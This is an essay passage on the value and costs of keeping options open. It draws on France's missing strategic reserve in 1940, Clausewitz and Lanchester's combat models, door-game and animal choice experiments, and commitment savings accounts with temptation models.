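Germany attacked the Netherlands, Belgium and France on 10 May 1940. The French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, expected the main attack to come through the plains of Belgium, and he sent his best armies and the British north to meet it. On his right, a chain of forts called the Maginot Line protected the border with Germany. The Ardennes, a region of wooded hills that French generals thought impassable for a large modern army, lay between these armies and the forts. Churchill (1949) writes in *Their Finest Hour* that the French had no permanent fortifications and only two divisions of professional troops on the fifty miles of front behind those hills, between Sedan and Hirson.

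The Seventh Army, in reserve near Reims about 80 kilometres from Sedan, had been best placed to help if that front broke. It had seven divisions, some among the most mobile in France. In March 1940 Gamelin reassigned it. If the Germans attacked, it was to race along the coast to Breda in the Netherlands, join up with ten Dutch divisions, and secure the mouth of the Scheldt. Alphonse Georges, who commanded the front under Gamelin, had warned him in December 1939 that a German attack in the north might be a diversion, and that if the real attack then came in the centre, the French would have nothing left to counterattack with.

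The Seventh Army moved so fast that by 12 May it had outrun its ammunition. On the 13th the Germans crossed the Meuse at Sedan and Dinant, and French headquarters still wasn't sure where the main attack was. By the time the Dutch stopped fighting on the 15th, the Seventh Army was already retreating. Churchill flew to Paris on the 16th. Gamelin showed him a map with a bulge at Sedan and explained that German tanks were pouring through a gap of fifty or sixty miles. Churchill asked, in English and then in French, where the strategic reserve was. Gamelin shrugged and answered "Aucune" ("None"). Four days later the tanks reached Abbeville, near the Channel, and cut off the armies in Belgium.

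Gamelin's answer was not literally true. By Churchill's account, Gamelin went on to list eight or nine divisions that he was pulling out of the Maginot Line, two or three armoured divisions that had not yet fought, and eight or nine more that would arrive from Africa in two or three weeks. Churchill telegraphed London that evening that the French would need at least four days to bring up twenty divisions. France still had many uncommitted soldiers, but few could reach the gap in time.

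### How much the missing reserve explains

French doctrine called for two forces to respond to an enemy breakthrough, one to seal the gap and one to counter-attack. A writer in Intersec (2024), a security magazine, argues that the French at Sedan had too few troops to do both and that a retained reserve would probably have been enough. On this view, the doctrine was sound. The writer also quotes the historians Don and Martin Alexander, who warn against judging the whole French army by the weak divisions at Sedan.

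The reserves France did have are a reason for doubt. WW2 Today's *Destination Dunkirk* identifies the intended "mass of manoeuvre" as three heavy armoured divisions. The Germans caught one of them refuelling on 15 May and wrecked it. The second scattered while moving up. The third reached the Sedan area on the 14th, but its corps commander spread its tanks to block roads instead of attacking. *The Sedan sector in detail*, on the site Weapons and Warfare, describes a similar failure in the high command, which kept misreading the Germans even after it knew that their main thrust was through the Ardennes. The French commander in 1914 had made an equally disastrous mistake, but he had time to repair it.

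Others trace the defeat to earlier causes. The historian Ernest May, quoted in The New York Review of Books, blames Allied planners for failing to prepare for surprise. Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat* lists six common explanations, including low morale, poor training of reservists and elderly commanders, and gives most weight to doctrine and policy. Churchill was at least as critical of the 43 divisions kept behind the Maginot Line and the Rhine, although the forts were supposed to free troops for use elsewhere.

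Sending the Seventh Army to Breda was probably the most damaging decision. An army near Reims could have reached Sedan within a day or two, and even a clumsy counter-attack might have kept the Germans from reaching the sea within a week. But the argument that it would have won the battle assumes that French headquarters would have used it better than they used the armoured divisions. Gamelin's plan also had some merit beforehand, since it offered ten Dutch divisions in exchange for a reserve he might not need.

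The armies in Belgium also had the option of retreating south before the Germans closed the gap behind them. In *We Shall Fight on the Beaches*, as Teaching American History reproduces it, Churchill told Parliament that only a rapid retreat could have saved them, but that it would have meant abandoning Belgium and almost certainly losing its army of over twenty divisions. Gamelin ordered a breakout to the south on 19 May, which Churchill thought at least four days too late. Two weeks after that speech, in *This Was Their Finest Hour* (1940), he said the delay had lost France fifteen or sixteen divisions and kept the whole British force out of action for the critical period. Yet in Paris on 16 May Churchill himself had been inclined towards a counter-attack, and he later admitted that the French were right to think a retreat imperative.

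### Keeping one's own options and taking the enemy's

The French army had taught the value of reserves for decades. Ferdinand Foch, who commanded the Allied armies in 1918, lectured on it at the French staff college around 1900, and Hilaire Belloc later translated the lectures as *The Principles of War*. Foch's "economy of force" meant using small detachments to find the enemy, pin him down and guard against surprise, so that the general could keep nearly everyone else available to attack one point together. Foch compared the reserve to a club that the general keeps ready for a single decisive blow.

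Foch also thought that both sides fight over freedom of action, with each commander trying to keep his own and take away the enemy's. But he didn't want every officer to keep his own options open. One of his chapters treats freedom of action as a function of obedience. A subordinate may choose his means, but only to carry out the commander's plan.

André Beaufre, a young staff officer in 1940 who was with Georges on the night the news from Sedan arrived, made the struggle for freedom of action the centre of his theory. In his *Introduction to Strategy* of 1963, a general gains freedom of action through good economy of force and uses it to reach the decisive point. By this standard, an army that stays free to go anywhere but never reaches that point has failed.

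Basil Liddell Hart, a British officer who became a military writer, advised attackers to choose a line of advance that threatens several objectives at once. The defender then has to guard every road, although the attacker can take only one. Liddell Hart's favourite example was General William Sherman's march through Georgia in 1864, during the American Civil War. Sherman moved between Macon and Augusta, so the Confederates had to worry about both, but he bypassed them and took Savannah. On 16 May 1940, Gamelin told Churchill that the German tanks could be making for either the Channel or Paris. The French government ordered its forces to defend Paris at all costs, but the tanks went to the Channel.

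The U.S. Army's current manual, *Tactics* (2023), combines these ideas. It advises attackers to continually reduce the enemy's options. In a turning movement, a force goes around the enemy's main position and threatens the area behind it. The enemy can then leave and fight on ground he has not prepared, or stay and risk encirclement. This is close to "power over", because the attacker controls the enemy's choices as well as adding to his own.

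The U.S. Army's *BCT Armor Reserve*, on armoured reserves for a brigade, quotes the official definition of a reserve: troops withheld at the start of an engagement to be available for a decisive movement. According to *Tactics*, the size of a reserve in an attack depends mainly on uncertainty about the enemy. In a hasty attack, when commanders know little, it can be up to a third of the force. In a deliberate attack, it should be big enough to defeat the counter-attack they expect. Commanders shouldn't weaken the main effort to create a reserve, and it needs to be at least as mobile as the most dangerous enemy ground force. A commander who sends in the reserve must name a new one.

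A writer in Armchair General explains that a unit with its own mission can't also be the reserve, because it will be preparing for the wrong task and may already be fighting when its commander needs it. By this standard, the Seventh Army stopped being a reserve in March, two months before the Germans attacked.

The manual's principle of never placing artillery in reserve seems to conflict with the case for holding forces back. A gun in action can switch to another target within range in minutes, so using it gives up few options, whereas an infantry division in close combat may be unable to leave. The benefit of holding something back therefore depends on how hard it would be to redirect once in use.

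### Clausewitz's objection

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* was published posthumously in 1832, accepted reserves within a battle but rejected most strategic reserves. His reasons for treating the two differently are some of the best arguments against keeping options open for their own sake.

In *On War*, Clausewitz imagines 1,000 men facing 500 who have another 500 behind them, out of range. He supposes that the larger group, standing closer together, takes twice as many hits for each shot fired, and that each side loses 200 men. Both sides then have 800, but 500 of the second side's men are fresh and have all their ammunition. He admits that his assumption about hits favors the smaller group too much and that the 1,000 might have driven it back at the outset. He still thinks almost any experienced officer would prefer the fresh troops.

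This advantage lasts only while the winner is disordered. Fresh troops that arrive a day later, once the winner has recovered, will share in the defeat. Campaigns are decided over longer periods than that, so there is no case for sending in troops one group after another. In a campaign, extra troops also aren't used up just by being present. A corps that stands near the battlefield and hardly fights is as good afterwards as if it had stayed at home, and it may have frightened the enemy into retreating. Clausewitz concluded that a strategist can never use too many troops and should use them all at once.

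In his next chapter Clausewitz agrees that a commander should keep troops in reserve against the unexpected, in proportion to his uncertainty. But he thinks uncertainty shrinks as the scale grows. A general may not learn where the enemy will cross a river until shortly before it happens, but the newspapers usually announce the line of an invasion before the war starts. Larger defeats are also harder to repair. He therefore calls strategic reserves "always more superfluous, always more useless, always more dangerous" the more general their purpose. He thinks it absurd to hold back any reserve for use only after the decisive battle.

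His example is Prussia in 1806, which Napoleon defeated in a single day at Jena and Auerstedt. Prussia had left 20,000 men in Brandenburg, too far away to reach the battlefield in time, and another 25,000 in its eastern provinces who were not yet ready for war.

The divisions that Gamelin expected from Africa fit this description almost exactly. The front at Sedan fits Clausewitz's exception, because he says surprises happen constantly in the defence of rivers, and the French were defending the Meuse. Events in 1940 counted against his claim about newspapers, since the Germans hid the direction of an attack by seven of their ten armoured divisions until it was under way. But when a commander knows the place and time of the decisive battle, Clausewitz's argument is hard to refute. A reserve is then like the dam planner's option to build later when no new information will arrive.

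### A hundred soldiers and two sectors

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of combat in 1914 that shows what is at stake. Suppose A soldiers fight B soldiers, all equally good, and each puts enemies out of action at a steady rate k. Then

dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA.

Multiplying the first equation by A and the second by B makes the right-hand sides equal, so A² and B² fall at the same rate and A² − B² stays constant. This is Lanchester's square law. If 100 soldiers fight 80 to the end, the 100 win with √(100² − 80²) = 60 still standing.

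Now suppose the defender has 100 soldiers and the attacker 80.

| What the defender does | Result |
|---|---|
| Knows the field and sends all 100 | Wins with 60 left |
| Knows the field, sends 60 and then 40 | Loses; the attacker has 35 left |
| Faces two possible sectors, puts 50 in each, and they fight one after the other | Loses; the attacker has 37 left |
| Puts 10 in each and keeps 80 in reserve, which arrives at once | Wins with 41 left in that sector |
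| The same, but the reserve arrives after the first 10 have fallen | Wins with 10 left in that sector |
| The same, but the late reserve arrives in two halves | Loses; the attacker has 56 left |

When the defender knows where the battle will be, holding soldiers back turns a comfortable win into a defeat, as Clausewitz would expect. When the attack could come in either of two sectors, a defender who keeps a reserve does nearly as well as one who knew the location in advance. He has 51 soldiers left instead of 60, counting the 10 in the sector that wasn't attacked. If he put all 100 in one sector, the attacker would enter the other unopposed half the time.

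The soldiers in each sector can delay the attackers only briefly while the reserve arrives. If each soldier puts one enemy out of action every ten hours, 10 soldiers hold off 80 for about an hour and a quarter, while the battle between 100 and 80 lasts eleven hours. Putting 20 in each sector doubles the delay to about two and a half hours but leaves only 60 in reserve, and 20 + 60 against 80 is a draw at best. Adding a third sector with 10 soldiers also produces a draw. If 40 of the 100 are stuck somewhere the attack never comes, as many French divisions were behind the Maginot Line, the other 60 lose however well their general uses them.

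### What the numbers leave out

The square law holds when soldiers aim at particular enemies, so that everyone on the larger side can find a target. If they fire blindly into an area, the larger force also gets hit more often, and both sides lose the same number. Lanchester's linear law then applies, and A − B stays constant instead. The defender who sends 60 and then 40 finishes with 20 soldiers, the same as if he had sent all 100 together. Clausewitz's example, in which forces of 1,000 and 500 men lose 200 each, fits this law. Whether it is a mistake to send troops in stages therefore depends partly on how the soldiers fire.

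The evidence for both laws is mixed. J. H. Engel found in 1954 that the square law closely matched American losses on Iwo Jima, but later researchers who used daily records from Kursk and the 1944 Ardennes counter-offensive found that no simple version fit well. Neither law accounts for exhaustion, panic or terrain.

The model also includes only soldiers, although the French defeat depended largely on control of ground. In the model, a defender who sent the reserve to the wrong sector could let the attacker through, gather the defender's 90 remaining soldiers, and beat the attacker's 79 the next day. In France, German tanks broke through the front and cut off supplies to armies that were still undefeated.

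The defender in the table also knows which attack is real as soon as it starts. The French did not, and a clever attacker will feint to draw the reserve away, as the Germans in a sense did in May 1940 by advancing into Belgium and the Netherlands. The model also omits signals between the two sides, such as burning one's own bridges to convince the enemy that one will not retreat.

Moving a reserve has become harder to hide. The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* (2026) reports that the Army's main operations manual has included an instruction to "protect against constant observation" since March 2025. An enemy that uses drones to spot a reserve as it sets off may hit it on the road. Spreading the reserve out makes it harder to find and destroy, but it tends to arrive in pieces. In the table, the late reserve of 80 that arrives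 in two halves loses.

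## The door game: people and animals who pay to keep choices available

A general who keeps a reserve has fewer soldiers at the front, but this can be worthwhile when he doesn't know where the enemy will attack. Psychologists have tested whether people will also pay to keep choices that bring them nothing extra. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, built a computer game in which players lose money each time they act to keep a choice available.

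### Three doors and a hundred clicks

The screen shows a red, a blue and a green door, each leading to a room. Clicking a door takes the player into its room, where each click pays a few cents, drawn at random from that room's range of payoffs. Moving to another room uses a click and pays nothing. The player has 100 clicks and keeps the winnings.

For some players, all three doors stay available throughout. For the others, every click shrinks the doors to the two rooms they are not in by a fifteenth of the original width. Clicking a shrunken door restores it to full size, but a door ignored for 15 clicks disappears for the rest of the game.

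In the first experiment, with 157 people, every room paid 3 cents a click on average, and the rooms differed only in how much the payoffs varied. The best plan was to enter any room and stay there. Players switched rooms 7.47 times on average when doors were permanent and 16.70 times when doors could vanish. Compared with staying put, the first group gave up 8 per cent of its earnings and the second 14 per cent. These losses were small, and the difference between the groups was about 18 cents a player. Players with permanent doors switched most during their first ten clicks, and the others during the next ten, when doors first came close to vanishing.

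A player who cycles through the three rooms has to switch about every seven clicks, or about 14 times a game, to keep all the doors open. The average player at risk of losing doors therefore switched often enough to keep every door open to the end.

That wasn't obviously foolish, because nobody had told the players that the rooms paid equally well. Someone who is still learning has a reason to keep a door open, just as the dam planner had a reason to leave the canyon wild. The second experiment, with 105 people and 50 clicks each, was designed to remove this reason. Some players first had 50 unpaid practice clicks in the same rooms. Others learned that the three averages were identical and saw a graph of the payoffs, though not which room had which. Both groups switched somewhat less than players who had neither practice nor information, but the threat still raised switching, with no detectable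 difference between the groups in the size of the increase.

Shin and Ariely also recorded when each player last visited the room they gave up on first. This was around click 10 when the doors were safe and around click 27 when they were under threat. They counted "pecking" too, which meant entering a room, clicking once and leaving again. Pecking gives up two payoffs for one new piece of information, and it is the clearest sign in the data of paying for nothing, but it was rare. Players under threat did it 0.36 times a game on average, compared with 0.07 for the others, so at least 64 per cent of the players under threat never did it.

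In the third experiment, 86 people practised for 100 clicks, and some of them then paid 3 cents for every switch on top of the lost click. Players under threat switched 13.26 times on average, and the others 5.36 times. The charge cut switching from 10.8 to 6.65, a difference of borderline statistical significance, but it did not remove the effect of the threat. Shin and Ariely describe the charge as doubling the cost of a switch, but their payoff table gives the rooms in this experiment an average of 10 cents a click. On those figures, the charge raised the cost from 10 cents to 13, so it was a milder test than they suggest.

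### Doors that reopen for free

People might keep doors open because they want to be able to choose later, or because they dislike watching something disappear. The fourth experiment was meant to separate these motives. Ninety-one people played in five groups, with rooms that paid 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents on average. In three groups, players could bring back a vanished door by clicking on a box where it had been, sometimes for a fee.

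| What happened to neglected doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| They stayed open | 6.06 |
| They vanished for good | 12.76 |
| They vanished, but reopened for free | 10.38 |
| They vanished, but reopened for 6 cents | 13.00 |
| They vanished, but reopened for 30 cents | 12.12 |

A door that reopens for free is as good as one that never closes, since one click takes the player into the room in both cases. Any measure of reachable futures, including empowerment and POWER, scores the two the same. But players switched far more when doors could vanish and come back. The size of the fee for reopening a door made no detectable difference, although players who wanted to keep choices available should have worked harder to avoid paying 30 cents, which takes about ten clicks to earn. Shin and Ariely concluded that people were avoiding the pain of losing options, and that a wish for flexibility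 mattered less.

The result is good evidence that flexibility isn't the whole explanation, but weaker evidence that it plays no part. The groups averaged about 18 people, and players who could reopen doors for free moved only about two-thirds of the way from the safe group's behavior to that of the group whose doors vanished for good. A real wish for future choices could account for some of the remaining third. Some players may also not have believed, or fully understood, that they lost nothing when a door closed. In a separate test, making the doors shrink more or less conspicuously didn't change what players did, so the animation probably isn't responsible.

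If Shin and Ariely are right, the players' motive was aversion to loss, which is narrower than a taste for options. It would make people defend the doors they have but give them no reason to look for new ones. The game never let players pay for a fourth door, so it didn't test whether they would.

### When keeping a door open is sensible

Switching loses money in this game because the rooms never change. Suppose that a player is earning 3 cents a click with 41 clicks left, and that another room may have improved to 5 cents a click. If it has, moving there gains the player 77 cents. If it hasn't, going there, clicking once and coming back costs 6 cents. Assuming one click is enough to tell, the visit is worth making if the chance of improvement is above about 7 per cent. With only five clicks left, the chance would have to be above about 55 per cent. A visit that is a mistake in the game can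 therefore be sensible where options change, and players bring expectations about the world into the laboratory.

In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. They expected people to let some doors go more easily when there were so many. Keeping all nine open would have taken at least nine of every fifteen clicks, leaving six to earn points. In one version, every room gave 3 points on average, and players whose doors could vanish still had four to six open at the end. They switched rooms about four times in their last ten clicks, when an open door had almost no future use. In the other version, three rooms gave 1 point, three gave 3 and three gave 5. Players whose doors could vanish then kept only one to three open, and they mostly abandoned the low-scoring rooms.

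These figures are rough because each group had only eight people, and individuals differed a great deal. When doors were safe and all rooms paid the same, six people soon settled on one room while two kept switching rooms for all 300 clicks. Still, the comparison suggests that people hold on to options mainly when they can't tell them apart. Shin and Ariely's fourth experiment fits this reading, since its best and worst rooms differed by only a cent a click and the payoffs overlapped heavily.

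In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) varied only what people believed about the game. Their 63 students played slot machines in three imaginary casinos, each with three rooms and a budget of 100 clicks. The instructions said that machines in Consumo paid less the longer someone stayed with them, machines in Cresco paid more, machines in Firmitas stayed the same, and leaving a room reset its machine. In fact the payoffs followed the same pattern in all three casinos, with one room slightly better than the next.

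In Firmitas, the threat of losing rooms raised the number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9, much as in the original game. The rise was much larger in Consumo, which makes sense if people expect their current machine to run down and need somewhere else to go. With experience, the students switched less and spent more of their clicks in the better rooms. But under threat in Consumo, their average payoff in the last 25 clicks was 56.2 points, compared with 58.6 in Firmitas, so keeping rooms open also left them knowing less about which room was best.

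The threat still raised switching in Cresco, where a player gains by staying put. Neth and colleagues reply that outside the laboratory nobody can be sure a good option will stay good, so some reluctance to lose alternatives may be a sensible habit. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and it could be used to justify almost any amount of switching. The habit also explains the free-reopening result only if people apply it without checking whether the door is permanently gone.

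Navarro returned to the problem with Tran and Baz in 2018, using one task with fixed payoffs and another in which payoffs drifted over time. They compared people with a standard learning model that keeps a running estimate of each option's payoff and chooses an option more often the likelier it is to be the best. The model matched people very well when payoffs drifted and no option could vanish, but people departed from it systematically when neglected options could vanish. Part of the original effect therefore seems to be real and to persist where keeping alternatives is often worthwhile. A model that also included planning for the risk of losing an option might explain more of it.

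### Rats, pigeons and monkeys

Other animals are also drawn to choice, which suggests that the attraction does not come from human experiences such as shopping and careers advice. In 1970 Voss and Homzie reported that rats in a maze took a path that offered a choice of routes over a direct path, although both led to the same outcome. In 1975 Charles Catania found that pigeons preferred to peck a key that gave them a choice of keys that produced a reward, rather than one that gave them a single such key.

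A choice of keys also gives a bird more to look at, so in 1980 Catania and Terje Sagvolden controlled for this by having both sides lead to four keys in two colours. One side had three green keys that could produce food and one red key that never did, and the other had one green key and three red ones. The pigeons still preferred the side with three green keys. Catania and Sagvolden suggested that evolution may have favoured animals that prefer more options. A bird with two sources of food still has one if the other fails. But in a 1981 experiment by Hayes and colleagues, pigeons preferred having a choice between a small early reward and a larger late one only when the small reward was reasonably attractive. Otherwise they preferred the option that led only to the larger one.

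Researchers at Georgia State University's Language Research Center tried to isolate the act of choosing in a 2014 experiment with six capuchin monkeys and five rhesus macaques. The monkeys did four simple computer tasks for food pellets. At the start of each round, a monkey picked one of two icons, which determined whether it or the computer set the order of the tasks. It had to finish all four either way.

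When the computer's order was random, the monkeys at first showed no preference between the icons. After 500 rounds with one pair of icons, six of the eleven preferred to choose. By the third pair, all eleven did. They may have preferred choosing for its benefits rather than for its own sake, since a monkey that sets the order can put its favourite tasks first and may get its food a little sooner.

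When the computer copied the monkey's last chosen order, this advantage disappeared and so did most of the preference. In the final test, only one of the eleven monkeys preferred to choose with the first pair of icons. By the third pair, four of the five macaques did. Two of the five capuchins still taking part preferred to choose with the second pair but not with the third. No monkey ever reliably preferred to have the order set for it. Englund and Cronin (2023), in *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, write that the monkeys kept their preference even when the order was copied, which is true of some of them after thousands of rounds.

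Perdue and Brown adapted the door game for monkeys and people in 2018. Participants chose between two icons on a screen. One gave 1 or 4 food pellets (points for people) and the other gave 2 or 3. Perdue and Brown first recorded which icon each participant preferred while both were always available. Then they made the neglected icon shrink and eventually disappear. People began to divide their choices more evenly between the two, which kept both on the screen. The capuchins did the same as a group, but individual capuchins and macaques varied widely.

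Englund and Cronin take this as a sign that access to choices has a value beyond that of the options themselves. However, the monkeys gave up little, whereas people in the original door game gave up money. Both icons gave an average reward of 2.5 and switching did not use up a turn, so a monkey that picked its less preferred icon gave up only its favourite level of risk.

Animals also have a practical reason to attend to things that are about to disappear. Babb (2024) describes tasks in which capuchins choose between a lasting item and one that vanishes if not taken first, like a moving insect beside a piece of fruit. Capuchins learn to take the vanishing item first and then the other, which gets them both items. An animal with that habit would also click on a shrinking icon, whether or not it cared about having a choice.

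Some animal welfare evidence supports a stronger conclusion, that being able to affect its surroundings is good for an animal even if it rarely uses the ability. Englund and Cronin distinguish choice, selecting from alternatives, from control, the ability to produce a desired result predictably. Monkeys that could press a lever to avoid an unpleasant noise had levels of the stress hormone cortisol similar to those of monkeys that never heard it, while monkeys without control had higher levels. Two captive polar bears showed less repetitive behaviour and played together more when they had access to private dens than when the dens were shut, though they spent only 2 per cent more of their time in them. This was only one pair, and a den might be useful mainly at the few moments when a bear wants to get away from something. Time spent can also be a misleading measure of how much something matters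 to an animal. Farmed mink spent far longer in nest boxes than in swimming baths but worked much harder to reach the baths, and only losing the baths raised their cortisol.

### People who choose to choose

Experiments on people find a similar liking for choice and can measure how much reward they will give up for it. In a 2023 paper, Munuera and colleagues let people either choose between options themselves or perform an action the computer had selected. People preferred to choose when the rewards were equal, including when the reward was certain, and many accepted a lower chance of reward to be able to choose. The researchers fitted a model to each person's decisions and estimated that 28 per cent of people focused particularly on the worst result that could follow from choosing. These people became less keen on choice as the risk rose.

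When Munuera and colleagues also weakened the link between what people selected and what they got, people who had just followed the computer were less inclined to start choosing, but those already choosing mostly continued. Mistry and Liljeholm found in 2016 that people prefer situations in which the results of the available actions differ more from one another, even if the expected reward is the same. Together these findings fit empowerment better than a count of available options.

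A study of the online game Little Alchemy 2 suggests the same about play. Players start with four elements and combine them into as many as 720 objects. In 2023, Brändle and colleagues analysed the moves of 29,493 players. Players tended to make objects that could go into many further combinations, but not in a version without recognizable objects, where they couldn't guess what would combine with what. Because the goal is to discover objects, players could have chosen useful ingredients to reach it, without valuing possibilities for their own sake. The study is still good evidence that people can recognize which states open up more futures when they know something about the world.

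### Too much choice

Adding more options can put people off. In a study published in 2000, Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery store. When the table displayed 24 jams, 60 per cent of passing shoppers stopped, and when it displayed 6, 40 per cent did. But 30 per cent of those who stopped at the small display bought jam, compared with 3 per cent at the large one. In a laboratory experiment, students who chose a chocolate from 6 were more satisfied with it than those who chose from 30, and much more likely to take their payment in chocolates instead of cash.

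Psychologists and marketers eagerly took up the result, but other researchers had trouble repeating it. In 2010 Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 published and unpublished experiments, with about 5,000 participants in total, and found that the average effect of having more options was almost zero. The results varied widely, with some experiments finding that more options made people less likely to choose or less satisfied, and others finding the reverse. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman argued in 2015 that more options are more likely to do harm when the options are hard to compare, the decision itself is difficult, people don't know what they want, or they mean to choose instead of just looking.

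Too many jams may therefore be a problem for a shopper who has no favourite, but not for someone looking for apricot. This limits Kreps's account, in which a larger menu is valuable because people are uncertain about their future tastes. His formula assumes that finding the best item takes no effort, but for a real shopper, uncertainty can make a menu both more valuable and harder to use. Maisy Englund and Michael Beran looked for the same problem in rhesus macaques and capuchins and reported in 2022 that they had found no evidence of it in a computer task.

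The overload experiments also do not show that people dislike having options. More shoppers walked up to the larger display, attracted by the choice, but the work of choosing then discouraged them.

### Paying to stay in charge

Nobody else is involved in the door game, so at most it could reveal a taste for "power to". Economists have come closer to the ordinary meaning of power by studying whether people pay to keep a decision right, the authority to decide something that someone else could decide instead.

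Owens, Grossman and Fackler let participants bet on either their own or a partner's answer to a quiz question. Given what they believed about their chances, participants would have bet on themselves 56 per cent of the time if they had wanted only money, but they did so 65 per cent of the time. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings to keep control.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz used a more careful method in a 2014 paper. Each participant in charge of a project stated the minimum effort a subordinate would have to make before the participant would hand over the decision. At that level of effort, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive. Later the same people put a price on the gambles that these two choices amounted to, this time with no authority attached. On average, they valued the gamble from handing over the decision about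 a sixth more than the one from keeping it. They had treated the two as equal when control was involved, so the difference measures what they paid to keep control.

People may want to make a decision themselves because they want to have options, because they want to determine what happens to someone else, or because they don't want anyone else to determine what happens to them. Neri and Rommeswinkel designed an experiment to separate these motives. They found that people valued decision rights mostly because they disliked other people interfering in their outcomes, and that preferences for freedom and for power over others mattered less. This suggests that a person who refuses to hand over a decision is more likely to be protecting her independence than seeking power over others.

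Some people do want power over others. In experiments published in 2020, Pikulina and Tergiman offered participants the chance to determine another person's payment, with no other benefit to themselves. A substantial share accepted less money to have that power. Kindness, spite and confusion did not explain their choices, and participants valued the power more when it gave them more discretion over the other person's result. The experiments used small sums in a laboratory, and the preference probably varies from one part of life to another. But unlike the door game, they involved power over another person.

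## A locked savings account: when an agent alone does better with fewer options

Players in the door game gave up money to keep doors open, but some bank customers in the Philippines gave up the right to withdraw their own savings, for no extra interest. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) report a trial of these accounts in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*. They ran it with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank on the island of Mindanao.

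### An account that stays shut

Each customer who opened the account, called SEED, chose either a date or a sum, and couldn't withdraw money until that date or until they had saved that sum. The bank made exceptions for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moves out of the area, but asked for documents. SEED paid 4 per cent a year, the same as an ordinary account. Customers didn't have to pay in anything after the opening deposit of 100 pesos, about $2. Almost half of them were saving for a celebration such as Christmas or a local fiesta.

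The economists surveyed 1,777 current and former customers, whom they had assigned at random to three groups. Marketers tried to visit the 842 people in one group at home, to talk to them about saving and offer them SEED. Another 466 got the same talk and set savings goals, but were not offered SEED. Marketers did not visit the remaining 469. Of the 710 people who received the offer, 202 (28 per cent) opened an account.

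After a year, bank savings had grown by 411 pesos more per person in the first group than in the group without visits. This was about 82 per cent of what the first group had held at the start, and the average includes everyone who turned the account down. If the offer had no effect, chance would still produce a gap that large between 5 and 10 per cent of the time. The first group's savings grew by 288 pesos more than those of people who got only the talk, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The result is clearer on a measure less sensitive to a few large savers. People in the first group were 6.4 percentage points more likely than those who got only the talk to have raised their savings by more than a fifth.

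Half the accounts never received anything beyond the opening deposit. By the end of the year, 110 accounts had reached their unlock date, and customers left the money in all but one. They may have liked the lock, but many had little to withdraw.

*Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) found that after 32 months the gain had shrunk to 33 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Only 26 of the 202 customers had spent the money on the goal they had named. The economists suggest four possible explanations: the bank should have kept promoting the account, people found ways round the lock, they moved to other ways of tying up money, or the account never really helped them. They doubt the last because, in a survey, people who received the offer were more likely to say they regretted spending. But the survey took place after one year, so it can't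 rule out disappointment that came later.

Some customers may have wanted to lock the money away from relatives. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2010), in *Female Empowerment*, found that being offered the account gave women more say in household decisions. This is an effect on other people, so it belongs with the next case.

### Ulysses and the hamburger

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore anything he says until the ship has passed. The economist Robert Strotz made this kind of self-binding part of economic theory in 1955. In his model, a person's preferences change over time, so someone who makes a plan may want to stop their later self from undoing it.

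The survey in the Philippines tested for such changes by having people choose between 200 pesos now and a larger sum in a month, and then between the same two sums in six and seven months. Suppose a saver values any money she has to wait for at 60 per cent of its face value, however long the wait. She takes 200 pesos today over 300 in a month, because the 300 is worth only 180 to her. When the choice is between six and seven months, she has to wait for both sums, so she compares 120 with 180 and chooses the 300. But in six months she will face the first choice again and take the 200, unless she chooses a lock today that prevents it.

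A little over a quarter of the people surveyed were more patient about the distant choice than the near one. Women in this group were about 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open a SEED account, although the estimate is imprecise. Men showed no clear difference.

The ordinary account gives the saver every option that the locked one does, since she could leave the money alone. A measure like POWER, which assumes that the agent always follows the best policy, therefore can't rank the locked account higher. In practice, she reaches the 300 pesos only with the locked account. If "reachable" means what she would manage to do, someone who identifies power with reachable futures can say that the lock made the 300 pesos reachable.

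That reply fails in another model. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider a woman who prefers a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning, but craves a hamburger at noon. They value a menu A at

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over everything on the menu. Here u(x) is what x is worth to her if it is the only item, and v(x) is how strongly it tempts her. The formula takes the best compromise between the two and subtracts the strongest temptation available. Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and no temptation, and the hamburger has u = 4.

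| Menu | How tempting the hamburger is | What she eats | Worth of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish only | – | Vegetarian dish | 10 |
| Hamburger only | 3 or 8 | Hamburger | 4 |
| Both | 3 | Vegetarian dish | 7 |
| Both | 8 | Hamburger | 4 |

With a temptation of 3, she eats the vegetarian dish whether or not the hamburger is on offer, but resisting the hamburger leaves her worse off by 3. She would give up as much as 3 to eat somewhere that doesn't serve hamburgers. There she would eat the same meal and be better off, even with one fewer option. For Kreps's cinema-goer, who is unsure of her future mood, adding options to a menu never makes it worse.

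In Strotz's model, removing an option is never a clear gain, because the later self who wanted it is worse off. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences all day, so she can clearly gain from losing a tempting option. When people always give in to temptation, the two models predict the same behaviour, so a customer's decision to open a locked savings account does not show which model fits them.

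Gul and Pesendorfer assume that only the most tempting item matters. If a menu with a hamburger and a menu with a cake are each worth 7, a menu with both is also worth 7. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that this assumption rules out plausible cases, such as someone who finds two things harder to resist than one and so values the combined menu less than either. They replace it with two other assumptions, one of which is that for any menu, the person would rather commit now to some item on it than choose later.

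### Choosing the wrong lock

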